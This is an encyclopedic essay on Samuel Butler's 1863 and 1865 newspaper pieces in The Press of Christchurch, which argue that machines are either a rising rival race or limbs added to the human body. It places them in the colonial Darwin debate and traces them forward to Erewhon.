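# Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865)

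## Butler in New Zealand and the newspaper debate about Darwin

"Darwin among the Machines" and "Lucubratio Ebria" are two short essays on machines and evolution by the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902), later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Both appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the first, a letter to the editor published on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius, Butler argued that machines are a new form of life that will come to rule humanity, and that people should destroy every one of them. The second, whose Latin title roughly means "drunken night-work", followed on 29 July 1865. In it he rejected the earlier view and described machines as limbs that people add to their own bodies. Both essays presuppose Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and the first appeared during a quarrel about that book in The Press, which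 Butler had started and was still contributing to under a different pseudonym.

Butler was a clergyman's son who graduated from Cambridge in 1858, declined ordination and persuaded his father to pay for his emigration. According to Robinson's *Butler, Samuel* (1990), an entry in the Dictionary of New Zealand Biography, he sailed on 1 October 1859, landed in January 1860 at Lyttelton, the port for Christchurch, and set up a mountain sheep run that he named Mesopotamia. The run grew to about 55,000 acres, and his capital doubled in four years. He spent more and more time in Christchurch, where he wrote for The Press. He left for England in June 1864, so the second essay, published in 1865, reached the paper by sea.

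### Cats, quail and famine

Butler's first piece on Darwin was an unsigned dialogue in The Press of 20 December 1862, which R. A. Streatfeild reprinted in Butler's posthumous *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker, "F.", defends the *Origin*. The other, "C.", has struggled through the book and dislikes it. C. has taken from it only that men come from monkeys, monkeys from something else, and so on down to duckweed. F. replies by asking C. to agree to a few plain statements, one at a time.

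F. begins by saying that all plants and animals breed so fast that they would overstock the world if nothing checked them. On a good run 500 ewes soon become 5,000, and the settlers' cats have multiplied in the same way. Quail were plentiful before the cats came, because they had food and the tussock grass gave them enough cover from hawks, but it did not protect them from cats. F. predicts that in a year or two the cats will have thinned out the larks as well and will have little left to eat but the occasional dead lamb or sheep. Famine will then kill great numbers of the weak, slow and stupid cats, leaving the strongest and smartest to breed. The cats will improve, just as a flock does when the farmer culls it carefully.

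Culling only selects the best of the existing cats, so F. also needs the premise that offspring resemble their parents but differ slightly, and pass on some of those differences. Sheep farmers knew this, since they relied on it to improve their animals. Together the premises give Darwin's natural selection, in which inherited variations that help an organism survive and breed become more common. F. grants that nobody could believe the camel and the pig grew so far apart in six thousand years, but finds it "not incredible" in six hundred million. Anyone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has to show that variation has a limit and that Darwin's theory exceeds it.

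C. objects that the theory destroys Christianity, because without the fall of man there is nothing to redeem. F. believes in both and holds that the conflict can only be apparent, but he offers no way to resolve it, and C. leaves unconvinced.

The comparison with the farmer may have been more useful to Butler than he realised at the time. Wild cats are culled by famine, but sheep are culled by a farmer for a purpose, and people plainly select machines in the same way. In June 1863 Butler, writing as Cellarius, argued that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals.

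### A colony full of newcomers

Readers in Canterbury, the province around Christchurch, could check the story of the quail and others like it for themselves. On 22 January 1863 Darwin wrote to Julius von Haast, the provincial geologist and a friend of Butler's, to suggest that local naturalists keep a yearly record of how European weeds and insects spread and which native plants failed. Haast replied in July 1863 with many examples. The Norwegian rat had destroyed the native rat. The European housefly drove away the native bluebottle, and settlers carried it inland in bottles and boxes for that purpose. Watercress choked the river Avon, and clearing it cost Christchurch many hundred pounds a year. Some station owners paid sixpence a tail for wild pigs, and hunters killed as many as 22,000 on a single run without visible effect.

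Haast also repeated, as "a very true one", a saying he attributed to the Māori, that just as the white man's rat, fly and clover had driven out the native kinds, the Māori would disappear before the white man. The prediction proved false, but Haast's agreement with it shows how readily educated colonists applied the idea to peoples as well as rats. Cellarius needed only to extend it to mankind as a whole. He wrote that he had often heard people debate what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth".

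Butler ended "Darwin among the Machines" by offering its subject free of charge to "the members of the Philosophical Society". He probably meant the Philosophical Institute of Canterbury, which first met in August 1862 and elected Haast president. Darwin and Haast both called it a "Society" in their letters, and Butler knew Haast well. If Butler was joking, the Institute was a fitting target, because Haast had explained the *Origin* to the members and the public in his inaugural address. Haast told Darwin in December 1862 that he had done so to protect them "against the prejudices of bigoted people". In August 1863 the Institute unanimously elected Darwin an honorary member, with clergymen among those who voted for him.

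### The "Barrel-Organs" dispute

A less friendly churchman attacked Darwin's theory in "Barrel-Organs", an unsigned leading article that The Press ran on 17 January 1863. He referred in passing to Butler's dialogue. He borrowed the philosopher Dugald Stewart's idea that human invention may be like a barrel-organ, with a fixed number of tunes, and presented Darwin's theory as a repeat. According to the article, Darwin's grandfather Erasmus had already proposed it in the eighteenth century, as had Lord Monboddo, who supposed that men lost their tails by sitting on them. He also saw traces of it in Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burnt in 1600. The article closed with a jibe about polar bears that swim about catching flies until they get the fins they wish for.

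Butler answered on 21 February as "A.M.", a supposedly neutral reader with complaints about both sides. A.M. first criticised the dialogue harshly, calling its author a partisan who was "deficient in scientific caution" and evidently pleased with himself. He then summarised "Barrel-Organs" as a string of non sequiturs, in which Darwin is wrong because Bruno was a pantheist and went to the stake, and because a church in a neighbouring settlement has a barrel-organ that plays jigs before the psalms. He also called the misreading of Darwin's passage about the bear disgraceful. Darwin had only reported that the explorer Samuel Hearne once saw a black bear swimming for hours with its mouth open, catching insects almost like a whale. A.M. advised readers to wait until the naturalists of Europe had settled the matter.

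The correspondent who had written "Barrel-Organs" replied on 14 March as "The Savoyard" with a passage from Erasmus Darwin's *Botanic Garden*. The passage suggested that the first insects were parts of flowers that had broken loose and gained wings, fins or claws through their "ceaseless efforts" to feed and protect themselves. A.M. had implied that no such passage existed. Four days later he conceded that it did, but denied that it mattered. He wrote that a man who speculates has glimpsed something far off that he cannot make out, while a man with a theory has looked at it long and steadily until he is clear about what it is. He added that finding the egg takes nothing away from the chicken.

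On 11 April The Savoyard quoted another sentence about the bear from his copy of the *Origin*. In it, Darwin saw no difficulty in natural selection making a race of bears more and more aquatic, until it produced a creature "as monstrous as a whale". The editor of The Press could not find the sentence in his own copy, a third edition, and guessed correctly that Darwin had withdrawn it. The modern editors of Darwin's correspondence confirm that Darwin cut it after the first edition. The page numbers that A.M. cited match the third, so he and The Savoyard had both quoted honestly from different editions. The Savoyard was right that Darwin had once imagined a bear turning into something like a whale, but the sentence does not justify his joke, because a bear in Darwin's account gains nothing by wishing. Bears that happen to suit the water better leave more young. Butler later based the 1865 essay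 on this contrast between organs that arise without intention and limbs that a creature adds on purpose.

A.M.'s last letter, a short note on hybrid ducks, is dated 17 May. In it he feared that everyone must be "dead sick of Darwin". The Press did not print it until 22 June, nine days after the letter from Cellarius.

In a letter to Darwin of 1 October 1865, Butler named the bishop of Wellington, Charles John Abraham, as the man he believed had attacked him. Streatfeild did not know what authority Butler had for this, but thought that Butler was close enough to the newspaper that he might have had private information. The editors of Darwin's correspondence leave the question open. Butler also told Darwin that he had overheard two or three people whose judgement he respected criticise the dialogue severely, so he "assumed another character" and took a cooler tone, although he was "really exceedingly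 angry".

Before "Darwin among the Machines" appeared under the name Cellarius in 1863, Butler had already attacked his own work in the same newspaper in apparent seriousness. He did so again in 1865, when "Lucubratio Ebria" corrected "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. Readers therefore cannot safely take the voice of either essay as Butler's own.

### Darwin's opinion of the dialogue

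Someone sent Darwin a copy of the dialogue without saying who had written it. On 24 March, almost certainly in 1863, he forwarded it to the editor of a magazine on the "very improbable chance" of a reprint. In his note, Darwin praised the dialogue for its spirit and for "so clear & accurate a view" of his theory. He also found it remarkable that it came from "a Colony exactly 12 years old", where he would have expected people to care only for "material interests". New Zealand had been a British colony since 1841, so he may have meant the Canterbury settlement, founded in 1850. No reprint seems to have followed.

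On 18 July 1863 Darwin wrote to Haast that the dialogue was "very amusing & really excellently done" and asked whether Haast had written it. Haast apparently corrected him, and Darwin's wife Emma noted on his copy that it was by Samuel Butler, grandson of the Bishop of Lichfield. The bishop had been headmaster of Darwin's school, and Butler's father had collected beetles with Darwin in the summer of 1828. Darwin's papers also contain a printed copy of the Cellarius letter.

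Butler and Darwin exchanged letters in the autumn of 1865, after Butler sent Darwin a pamphlet on the evidence for the resurrection. Butler wrote that the *Origin* had "thoroughly fascinated" him because it suggested so many questions, not because he knew any natural history. He enclosed A.M.'s first letter, and Darwin replied that it had amused him, especially the part where Butler criticised himself. Both men were sincerely friendly in 1865, though the friendliness did not last. Butler did not mention his essays on machines, although The Press had printed the second only nine weeks before.

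### Machines in Canterbury in 1863

Cellarius opens with his generation's pride in the daily "wonderful improvements" in machinery. Little of this progress was visible in Christchurch. The town had about 2,000 people in 1862, according to Christchurch City Libraries, and in June of that year its council approved the first street lighting, 62 kerosene lamps. A telegraph line to Lyttelton opened on 1 July 1862, according to both An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *Historical Development* (1966) and the city libraries.

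The province's first locomotive, the Pilgrim, came ashore at the river port of Ferrymead on 6 May 1863, five weeks before Cellarius wrote his letter, according to The Press's *100 Years Since First Railway Engine Landed* (1963). Workmen assembled it in a shed there while others finished the track, which was not complete until November. The line ran four miles from Christchurch to Ferrymead and opened on 1 December 1863 as the first public steam railway in New Zealand. Butler rode on the footplate that day as the representative of The Press, less than six months after Cellarius had called for war to the death against every machine. Forty years later, he still liked to recall a ride on that first engine.

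The railway tunnel through the hills to Lyttelton, 2.6 kilometres of hard volcanic rock, was by far the largest engineering work in the province. Moorhouse, the head of the provincial government, cut the first sod in July 1861, and the first passengers went through in December 1867, according to NZHistory's *First passengers traverse Lyttelton rail tunnel*. In June 1863 the miners were still years from meeting in the middle. About 140 of them worked in eight-hour shifts, day and night except on Sundays, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Lyttelton Railway Tunnel interpretation panel* (2020). They blasted with gunpowder, and Heritage New Zealand adds that horses hauled away the rock.

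The tunnel was also the reason The Press existed. James Edward FitzGerald, a former head of the province, founded the paper with a group of backers in 1861 because, as Te Ara explains, he thought the government unwise to borrow money for the tunnel. Little in the Cellarius letter suggests that it was part of that campaign. FitzGerald objected to the debt and the extravagance, not to steam, and Cellarius mentions neither the tunnel nor the railway. He takes his examples from clocks, watches and the *Great Eastern*, the giant British steamship. His readers knew steam power, since steamers called at Lyttelton. But when he wrote that more men every day were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, he was describing industrial Britain, which he had left nearly four years earlier, far more than a province of sheep runs.

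### Living machines before Butler

Other writers in Britain and America had already compared machines with living things. In *Coningsby*, an 1844 novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator describes the factories of Manchester and asks why anyone should say that the machine does not live, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He finds the greatest mystery in the sight of "machines making machines". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, discusses this passage alongside one from the July 1860 issue of the Atlantic magazine, in which Darwin's American friend, the botanist Asa Gray, used boats to explain natural selection to ordinary readers. A man fits a new rudder or rig to an old boat, which corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender", the changes would pass to their offspring, the best sorts would survive for each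 use, and one primordial boat would in time give rise to the skiff, the sloop and other types, while the intermediate forms went extinct. The chapter calls this perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology, but notes that Gray was not necessarily thinking of technology that could reproduce itself.

Neither the living machine nor the family tree of inventions was Butler's own idea in 1863. But Gray used boats only to make species easier to understand, while Butler started from the machines and asked what their descendants would do to ours.

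## The 1863 letter: machines as a new form of life that will rule humanity

In the letter of 13 June 1863, Butler writes as Cellarius, a modest amateur who uses the editorial "we", regrets knowing too little of natural history or machinery, and promises only "a few imperfect hints". He nevertheless argues for the rival-race view, the bold claim that machines are a separate kind of life and will outrank people.

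### A kingdom descended from the lever

Cellarius begins with the simple machines, which are the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, and treats them as the earliest forms of mechanical life. Then, since "analogy would lead us one step further", he derives them all from the lever. The wording echoes Darwin, who wrote that analogy would lead him to believe that all animals and plants descend from one prototype. The Savoyard had quoted that sentence in The Press three months earlier, so anyone who had followed the quarrel could have caught the allusion.

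Cellarius moves from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, and is "almost awestruck" at how far machines have come while plants and animals have barely changed. He concludes that machines form a new kingdom, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms of the naturalists. In his account, plants developed slowly out of minerals, animals came after plants, and machines have now come after animals. He doesn't think it matters that no machine of 1863 can think, because these machines are only the "antediluvian prototypes" of what will follow, and an observer who had seen only the first plants could not have predicted a horse.

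Butler's direct evidence that machines are alive is thin. He notes that people talk of "feeding" an engine and takes this as an admission that they regard it as alive, but people also talk of feeding a fire, which they do not think is alive. Most of his later steps do not depend on machines being alive. They require only that new machines derive from old ones with changes, that people copy some kinds more than others, and that people come to rely on them.

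### Selection by human use

Cellarius says that he lacks the learning to sort machines into genera and species or to trace the links between them, but he does name the process that formed them, "subservience to the use of man". He doesn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to fill in. People make a tool in slightly different versions, keep and copy the ones that serve them best, and discard the rest. The next changes are made to the versions they kept. Asa Gray had described the same steps for his boats, but in the passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* reprints, he called the process natural selection. Butler was more careful and called it "human selection" in a footnote.

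The footnote concerns rudimentary organs, shrunken parts that no longer do anything. Unborn calves, for instance, have upper front teeth that never cut through the gum. Darwin explained such parts as leftovers from ancestors that had used them, and Cellarius claims that a few machines have them too. A "learned brother philosopher" who saw the manuscript asked him for an example, and he pointed to the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On early pipes the knob was a broad, flat foot that let a smoker rest the bowl on a table without marking it, just as the rim under a tea-cup protects the table from heat. The foot then fell out of use and shrank.

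The useless knob on a pipe is a better example than the joking tone suggests. Nobody designing a pipe from scratch would add one, so it is evidence that pipe-makers copied earlier pipes. Cellarius also explains why such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals. He says people get rid of useless parts faster than nature does, although, unlike nature in the long run, they make mistakes.

His other evidence is size. Some of the lowest vertebrates were once far larger than their living descendants, and machines often shrink as they improve. The watch descends from the "cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century" and is no decline from them. Watches may one day replace clocks entirely, and clocks will then die out like the early saurians, the great prehistoric reptiles. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, describes how another machine of the period, the mangle used for pressing laundry,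 had shrunk by the Great Exhibition of 1851 from the huge box-mangle of the industrial laundries to something that fitted in a cottage. If Cellarius is right, size is a poor guide to how advanced a machine is, and the watch may be a better sign of what future machines will be like than the *Great Eastern*.

### The successor

Cellarius then asks what creature will follow man as master of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves. They are daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He gives no example, but the governor on a steam engine is the obvious one. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again, so nobody has to adjust it by hand.

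The comparison with intellect is more plausible than it first sounds. People came to dominate stronger animals largely by adjusting what they did to changing circumstances, and a governor transfers a little of that work from the attendant to the engine. On this reading, a machine could become formidable without thinking as a person does. But a governor only holds the speed that an engineer has chosen, and Cellarius gives no reason to expect that many such devices combined will start to choose for themselves.

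Butler next describes the machines as our moral superiors. They will feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition and will live in "perpetual calm". They will also be spared "the insolence of office" and the spurns that patient merit takes from the unworthy. He took both from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech, where they are among the miseries that make a man think of killing himself. The passage is hard to take seriously, since machines could not suffer these miseries anyway.

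The comedy still contains an argument. Much human wrongdoing comes from appetite and resentment, and a being with neither would not commit it. Cellarius's claim that machines surpass people in "self-control" is harder to defend, because self-control normally means mastering a passion and his machines have none. But an engine with a governor does control itself in the engineer's sense, and he may be playing on the two meanings.

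### Kept like horses and dogs

Cellarius expects man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", not to be exterminated. Man will probably be better off tame than he is now in his wild state. People on the whole treat their animals well because they have a use for them, and machines will have a use for people. Human servants will feed the machines, mend them, deliver their young, and bury their dead or turn the corpses into new machines. To show how deep such dependence goes, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain dies while a catastrophe cuts off foreign trade. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he says the machines would be "as badly off or even worse" if mankind vanished.

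So the promise of kind treatment rests on the machines' need for people. This is a stronger basis than their supposed calm, because even a selfish owner has reason to look after animals he cannot do without, but it secures kind treatment only while the need lasts. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing on evolving machines, read Butler as suggesting that the machines would look after people at least as long as the machines needed them for upkeep and reproduction.

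Butler had kept sheep, which makes the comparison less comforting. Cellarius says there can be "no doubt" that eating meat has added to the happiness of the lower animals, then reassures his readers that machines cannot eat people. He also says that domesticated man will "continue to exist, nay even to improve". Butler had used the same word, "improve", about culled sheep in his 1862 dialogue. Cellarius does not say how the machines will improve mankind, but a sheep farmer improves his flock by deciding which animals breed and which die.

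Cellarius is also inconsistent about how machines will reproduce. He writes that their birth will "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allows that they may eventually grow reproductive organs because people want them to. Nothing, he says, would please "our infatuated race" more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He admits that machines already help to make other machines, but "the days of flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" seem to him very remote. The courting engines are the broadest joke in the letter, and they appear in the passage with its most alarming implication. Cellarius says the machines will be kind because they need people, but he never connects this to his point that people are working hard to build machines that do not need them.

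### War to the death

Cellarius writes that more men tend machines every day, and more spend their whole working lives improving them. He thinks it is "simply a question of time" before machines hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt this for a moment.

Cellarius calls for immediate war on the machines. He wants every one destroyed, without exception, and a return to "the primeval condition of the race". By his own classification, the war would have to include crowbars and tobacco pipes as well as locomotives, because he calls the lever the ancestor of all machines and uses a pipe to illustrate their rudimentary organs. If anyone objects that such a war is impossible, he replies that this "at once proves that the mischief is already done", because people have then raised a race that they can no longer destroy, and have accepted their slavery.

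After calling for immediate war on the machines, Butler hands the subject over to the Philosophical Society. If the members take it up, he will try to work in the field himself "at some future and indefinite period". He would probably not propose a leisurely study of the machines' genera and species if he thought they had to be destroyed at once. Jokes like this do not settle what Butler meant by the letter, but its reasoning can be judged without knowing what he meant.

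### How much the speed of change proves

Cellarius infers from the rapid progress of machines that they will overtake mankind. But rapid growth often stops. A boy who grows three inches in a year does not keep growing at that rate. The progress of machines also partly reflects human ability, since they have advanced only as fast as people have worked on them.

Cellarius could shift the burden of proof, as F. did in the dialogue, by asking anyone who thinks machines will stop short of ruling to say where they will stop and why. That is a fair demand, and nobody in 1863 could have met it. He could add that he does not rely on speed alone, because the growth of self-regulation shows which way the machines are heading. Even so, he has shown only that machine rule is possible, although he claimed that it is beyond doubt.

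Butler's later version, in *Erewhon*, is more cautious. The writer of its anti-machine treatise fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity" with which they are changing. In a passage that Atmore (2014) quotes at length in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, he supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and compares this with what machines have done in the last thousand. He then asks whether it would not be "safer" to stop them early. Accepting this does not require certainty that the machines will win, so the argument from speed supports it much better than it supports the prophecy of 1863.

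### Whether people can breed a servant into a master

Cellarius relies on selection, which seems to count against his conclusion that machines will rule humanity. Darwin wrote in *The Origin of Species* that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects only for the good of the creature itself. People select machines as farmers select livestock, and centuries of breeding have given sheep heavier fleeces but no more control over the farm. If people keep the machines that serve them and scrap the rest, a thousand generations should likewise produce excellent servants.

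The best answer is that people select machines for usefulness rather than obedience, and a machine that needs less watching is usually more useful. Each buyer who prefers the self-acting model gives up a little control without trying to create a successor. Darwin had described how this happens with animals. A man who tries to keep the best dogs, "without any thought of modifying the breed", modifies it all the same. Darwin added that selecting for one feature can bring other changes with it, "often of the most unexpected nature". Machines could therefore end up with qualities nobody chose.

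Cellarius's argument gets some further support from Darwin's account of nectar. Flowers that produce more nectar attract more insects, which carry their pollen, so those flowers leave more seedlings and in the long run "gain the upper hand". Machines likewise multiply by being useful to people, so they can flourish while serving us. But the analogy does not show that machines will come to rule us, because the flowers gain the upper hand over other flowers and the bees remain free.

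Selection by human use can therefore make machines numerous, indispensable and less closely supervised. For machines to rule, something more has to happen, and Cellarius thinks he can already see it in the men "bound down as slaves" to tend them. But a shepherd also spends his days feeding, doctoring and lambing his sheep, and he is still their master because he decides which of them live and breed. By that standard people were still in charge in 1863, when the owner of an engine could break it up whenever he liked. Cellarius does not try to show that selection had begun to work in reverse, with the needs of machines determining which people prosper, although his claim depends on it.

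### Why anyone should fight kind rulers

Cellarius calls for war to the death against the machines just after describing them as "beneficent" rulers whose interests are "inseparable" from ours. This is odd, because if people will be better off under the machines, someone who wishes humanity well might be expected to welcome them. His imaginary disaster in Great Britain further weakens his case for deliberately destroying the machines. He uses it to show that a people that suddenly lost its animals would die in great numbers, and a people that suddenly destroyed its machines would presumably suffer in much the same way.

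He could answer that the kindness is temporary. Once machines can reproduce without help, they will have no more reason to look after people, so people should attack before then. This is a strong reply, but he can make it only if he withdraws the assurance that machines will always need people to reproduce.

Alternatively, he could say that comfort is not everything. His last paragraphs use words such as "servitude" and "bondage", and a person may reasonably prefer a hard life in freedom to a comfortable one in servitude. But Cellarius never says this, and he has spent most of the letter admiring the machines. Butler seems to have noticed the gap. Cellarius has to speak for both sides in the 1863 letter, but in *Erewhon*, as Atmore's extracts show, Butler gave the promise of kindly rule, in nearly the same words, to other people, and had the treatise's writer reject it with horror because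 he could not bear to think of his race "superseded or surpassed".

### Dependence and slavery

The letter closes with a dilemma that is clever but unfair. Butler argues that if people can destroy the machines, they should, and if they cannot, they are already slaves. He thus treats the objection that the war is impossible as evidence for his own view. He doesn't answer a reader who thinks that people could destroy their machines but would be foolish to do it.

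People can also be unable to give something up without being enslaved by it. Britain could not have given up wheat in 1863, and by Cellarius's own account it could not have survived the loss of its animals, yet he does not suggest that the British were slaves to wheat or sheep. He also says that people and machines depend on each other "for innumerable benefits", and mutual dependence cannot show which side is the master.

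The letter supports a better argument than the one Cellarius makes. Engineers, as he describes them, are trying to build machines that run, and eventually reproduce, without attendants, whereas no farmer is trying to breed wheat that can do without farmers. People and machines depend on each other today, but machines may therefore stop needing people while people still need them. A population that cannot live without its machines will then have no way to respond if they stop serving it. That is a real loss of freedom, and it comes about long before any machine gives an order, though it would be an exaggeration to call it slavery.

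Butler later took the practical difficulty seriously. Gillott notes that in *Erewhon* the enemy of machines concedes that people would die out within six weeks without any, and settles for destroying the more recent inventions. Taylor and Dorin go further, saying that Butler already believed in 1863 that mankind had passed the point of no return, but the letter's wording does not quite support this. Cellarius says that the mischief is done only if someone insists that the war is impossible, and a few lines earlier he calls for it as though people could still win.

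## The 1865 essay: machines as human limbs, and where the two views part

In "Lucubratio Ebria", from July 1865, Butler argued that machines are limbs people have added to their own bodies. If that is right, the war Cellarius called for in 1863 makes no sense, because there is no rival race to fight.

### A dream after whisky

"Lucubratio Ebria" (Latin for "drunken night-work") opens with its narrator describing a habit he will neither defend nor excuse. Towards the small hours he drinks a single glass of hot whisky and water, and he then becomes liable to a "prophetic influence". He sees "a sort of intellectual Siamese twins", one substance and the other shadow, and cannot free either without killing both. He therefore offers a draped figure and leaves the reader to tell the clothes from the body. Then he breaks off with "But there!" and sends the reader to the article.

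Butler was only pretending to have written the essay drunk. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, quotes a letter that Butler sent with the essay to someone at the newspaper, in which he said he had written hardly a sentence without deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey". Kerrigan is not certain that the whisky passage opened the essay when The Press first printed it.

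### The ape with the stick

The essay proper begins with animals. It says that the "chances and changes of many millions of years" shaped their limbs without their control or knowledge. Good ichthyosaurs bred others like them until a better form appeared. Then an ape learned to carry a stick, and others copied him. After millions of years of carrying sticks, his descendants had grown used to standing upright. They found that they could also beat their younger brothers with a stick, and later that they could use it as a lever.

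"Darwin among the Machines" traces every machine back to the lever, and "Lucubratio Ebria" starts from the same tool. In the 1865 essay, the lever is the first of man's "extra-corporaneous limbs" (limbs outside the body), and it makes him a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal with a backbone and machines.

Butler thinks that hand and mind grew together. An opossum can grip with its tail, but the tail is too far from its eyes. An elephant's trunk is better placed, and is probably the source of the animal's intelligence. Bees have a high civilisation but are "poorly off for hands" and have never thought of adding to their limbs, so their way of life changes only as slowly as their bodies do. People change their equipment every century, so their civilisation keeps changing too.

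This story is weakest in its claim that forethought separates human limbs from animal ones. The ape carried a stick for some other reason, and upright posture followed without being planned. In *Erewhon*, Butler has a defender of machines speak of "the earliest accidental use of the stick". The first step was therefore much like the unplanned changes that Butler attributes to the lower animals, and planning came later.

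Later thinkers have seriously argued for similar views of tools. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued in *Technics and Time* (1994) that human beings and their tools came into being together, so humans were not fully formed before they began using tools. Atmore compares the limb view with the theories of the psychologist Richard Gregory and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who hold that tools both give their users intelligence and extend it into the world around them.

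Butler supports his argument with disparaging and false claims about living peoples. He writes that "the lowest Australian savage" has "little save a rug and a javelin", and he calls the life of tribes with few implements "scarcely human at all". He says that the Chinese have failed to invent new limbs and that their civilisation has become as fixed as that of the ants. He gives no evidence for these claims. Aboriginal Australians built stone fish traps and made nets and grindstones. The Chinese printed books centuries before Europeans did, yet Butler dismisses Chinese invention while praising the printing press as one of the things that made his readers what they are.

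### Umbrellas, steamships and the Rothschilds

Butler concludes that the "previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was mistaken "to consider the machines as identities, to animalise them" and to expect their triumph over mankind. He still thinks that machines progress quickly and that people could not live as they do without them, but he now regards their progress as man's own. He does not identify a false step in the 1863 letter's argument.

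He then applies the idea to a well-equipped Englishman. Butler describes the man's umbrella as an organ he grows in wet weather. His watch matters more to him than his whiskers, and he keeps his memory in a pocket-book. As he ages he acquires spectacles, perhaps false teeth and a wig, and, if he is an especially fine specimen, "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". Butler treats a railway train as a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. Someone who can afford a passage on a P. and O. steamship adds part of the ship to himself and can go to England when he likes, while a poor man has only his legs and must stay where he is. Butler infers that rich and poor differ more in their physical organisation than the so-called races do, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen.

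Butler proposes to rate a man in horse-power, by the foot-pounds he has money enough to set in motion. A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot, and one horse-power is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so Butler's "thousand-horse man" commands 33 million foot-pounds a minute. A labourer with only his muscles can keep up about a tenth of one horse-power, well below even the "one-horse man" at the bottom of Butler's comparison.

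The coachman is a problem for the idea that machines are limbs, because he has purposes of his own and can quit. If he counts as his employer's limb, then a limb is anything that does what its owner wants, and some limbs have wills. Butler needs a stricter definition to be sure that machines will never be limbs with wills of their own.

He also says that the poor revere the rich as a dog reveres its master. The 1863 essay had used the dog comparison for mankind's future position under the machines. Butler at once admits that his remark about the rich is "open to question", and adds that a man with more limbs is more highly organised but not better. He counts a man's will and truthfulness as part of him too, and says that in someone like "the late Mr. Cobden", the free-trade politician, they may match all the horse-power he can influence.

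### Natural selection of things made on purpose

Butler writes that our ancestors added the plough, the spade and the ship to their bodies, and that "the new limbs were preserved by natural selection". This need not contradict his statement, just before, that people invent their limbs deliberately, because natural selection can act on a variation whatever produced it. A man may design a plough carefully without knowing whether it will outlast its competitors.

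But Butler does not say what is being selected. If farmers compare ploughs and keep the best, the process is the "human selection" of his 1863 footnote, and he has given up the useful distinction between it and natural selection. If peoples with good ploughs feed more children and displace their neighbours, natural selection is acting on the people, and their ploughs spread with them. The second reading fits his remark that the new limbs became part of human society. It still requires a different kind of inheritance from Darwin's, because a child is not born with a plough and can learn to make one from a stranger. Butler partly recognises this when he writes that men "are not merely the children of their parents" but also of the tools and institutions around them.

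Either way, he has conceded a point to Cellarius, because on this account people may plan each invention, but nobody plans which inventions will last or how they will affect their owners.

### Two views in one month

Butler evidently worked on two opposed pieces, "The Mechanical Creation" and "Lucubratio Ebria", in the same few months, so he did not simply move from the first view to the second. "The Mechanical Creation", his extension of the Cellarius letter, appeared in the *Reasoner*, a London journal, on 1 July 1865, four weeks before The Press printed "Lucubratio Ebria". Post from England could not reach Christchurch in four weeks, so he must have sent off "Lucubratio Ebria" before the London article appeared. He cannot have finished it much earlier, because Cobden had died only on 2 April.

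In "The Mechanical Creation", which Kerrigan quotes at length, Butler says it is not easy at first to decide whether machines are "the commencement of a new phase of life" or the means by which man's body is now changing and improving. He promises to draw out the inferences from each view in that article and "another that will follow it", but he never wrote the second article for London. In the first, he argues for the rival-race view without the call to war. He still expects machines to gain the upper hand, but he thinks they will go on serving human interests.

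By 1880 Butler misremembered when the second letter, "Lucubratio Ebria", had appeared. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he wrote that he had published it "a few days or weeks" after 13 June 1863 and had lost his only copy. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* he still placed it "shortly after the first". Anyone who relies on these accounts will take the limb view for a quick correction of the rival-race view, but Butler was still developing the rival-race view in 1865.

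### Both views in *Erewhon*

In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler gave the two views to different writers. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The treatise fills most of three chapters, and the last few pages present the view of a defender of machines, who regards them as human limbs.

The treatise in *The Book of the Machines* opens with the question of consciousness. The writer argues that anyone who had seen the earth as a hot cinder would have denied that consciousness could come from it, but it did. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots across the floor to the window. If behaviour like this involves some consciousness, the higher machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it involves none, then conscious people descend from unconscious things, and conscious machines might do the same.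 Atmore objects that the argument from the cinder contradicts the uniformity of nature, but new things can appear without any change in the laws of nature, as life presumably did. The argument shows that conscious machines are possible, which the defender of machines could accept because he disagrees with the treatise on other grounds.

### Whose purposes machines serve

The treatise's writer considers the objection that a machine dies out as soon as it stops being useful, so the steam engine can never be more than "a more economical kind of horse". He replies, in the middle chapter, *The Machines*, that machines "serve that they may rule". A man who improves them does well, while one who uses inferior machines or will not invent new ones falls behind in "the race of competition" and may even die.

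This describes business well, but people do the punishing, not machines. If a weaver keeps his old loom and goes bankrupt, it is because another weaver has a better one and customers want cheap cloth. Human purposes are at work throughout, even if nobody likes the result. The writer who sees machines as limbs can accept all this and still say that the loom has no more aims than a leg has.

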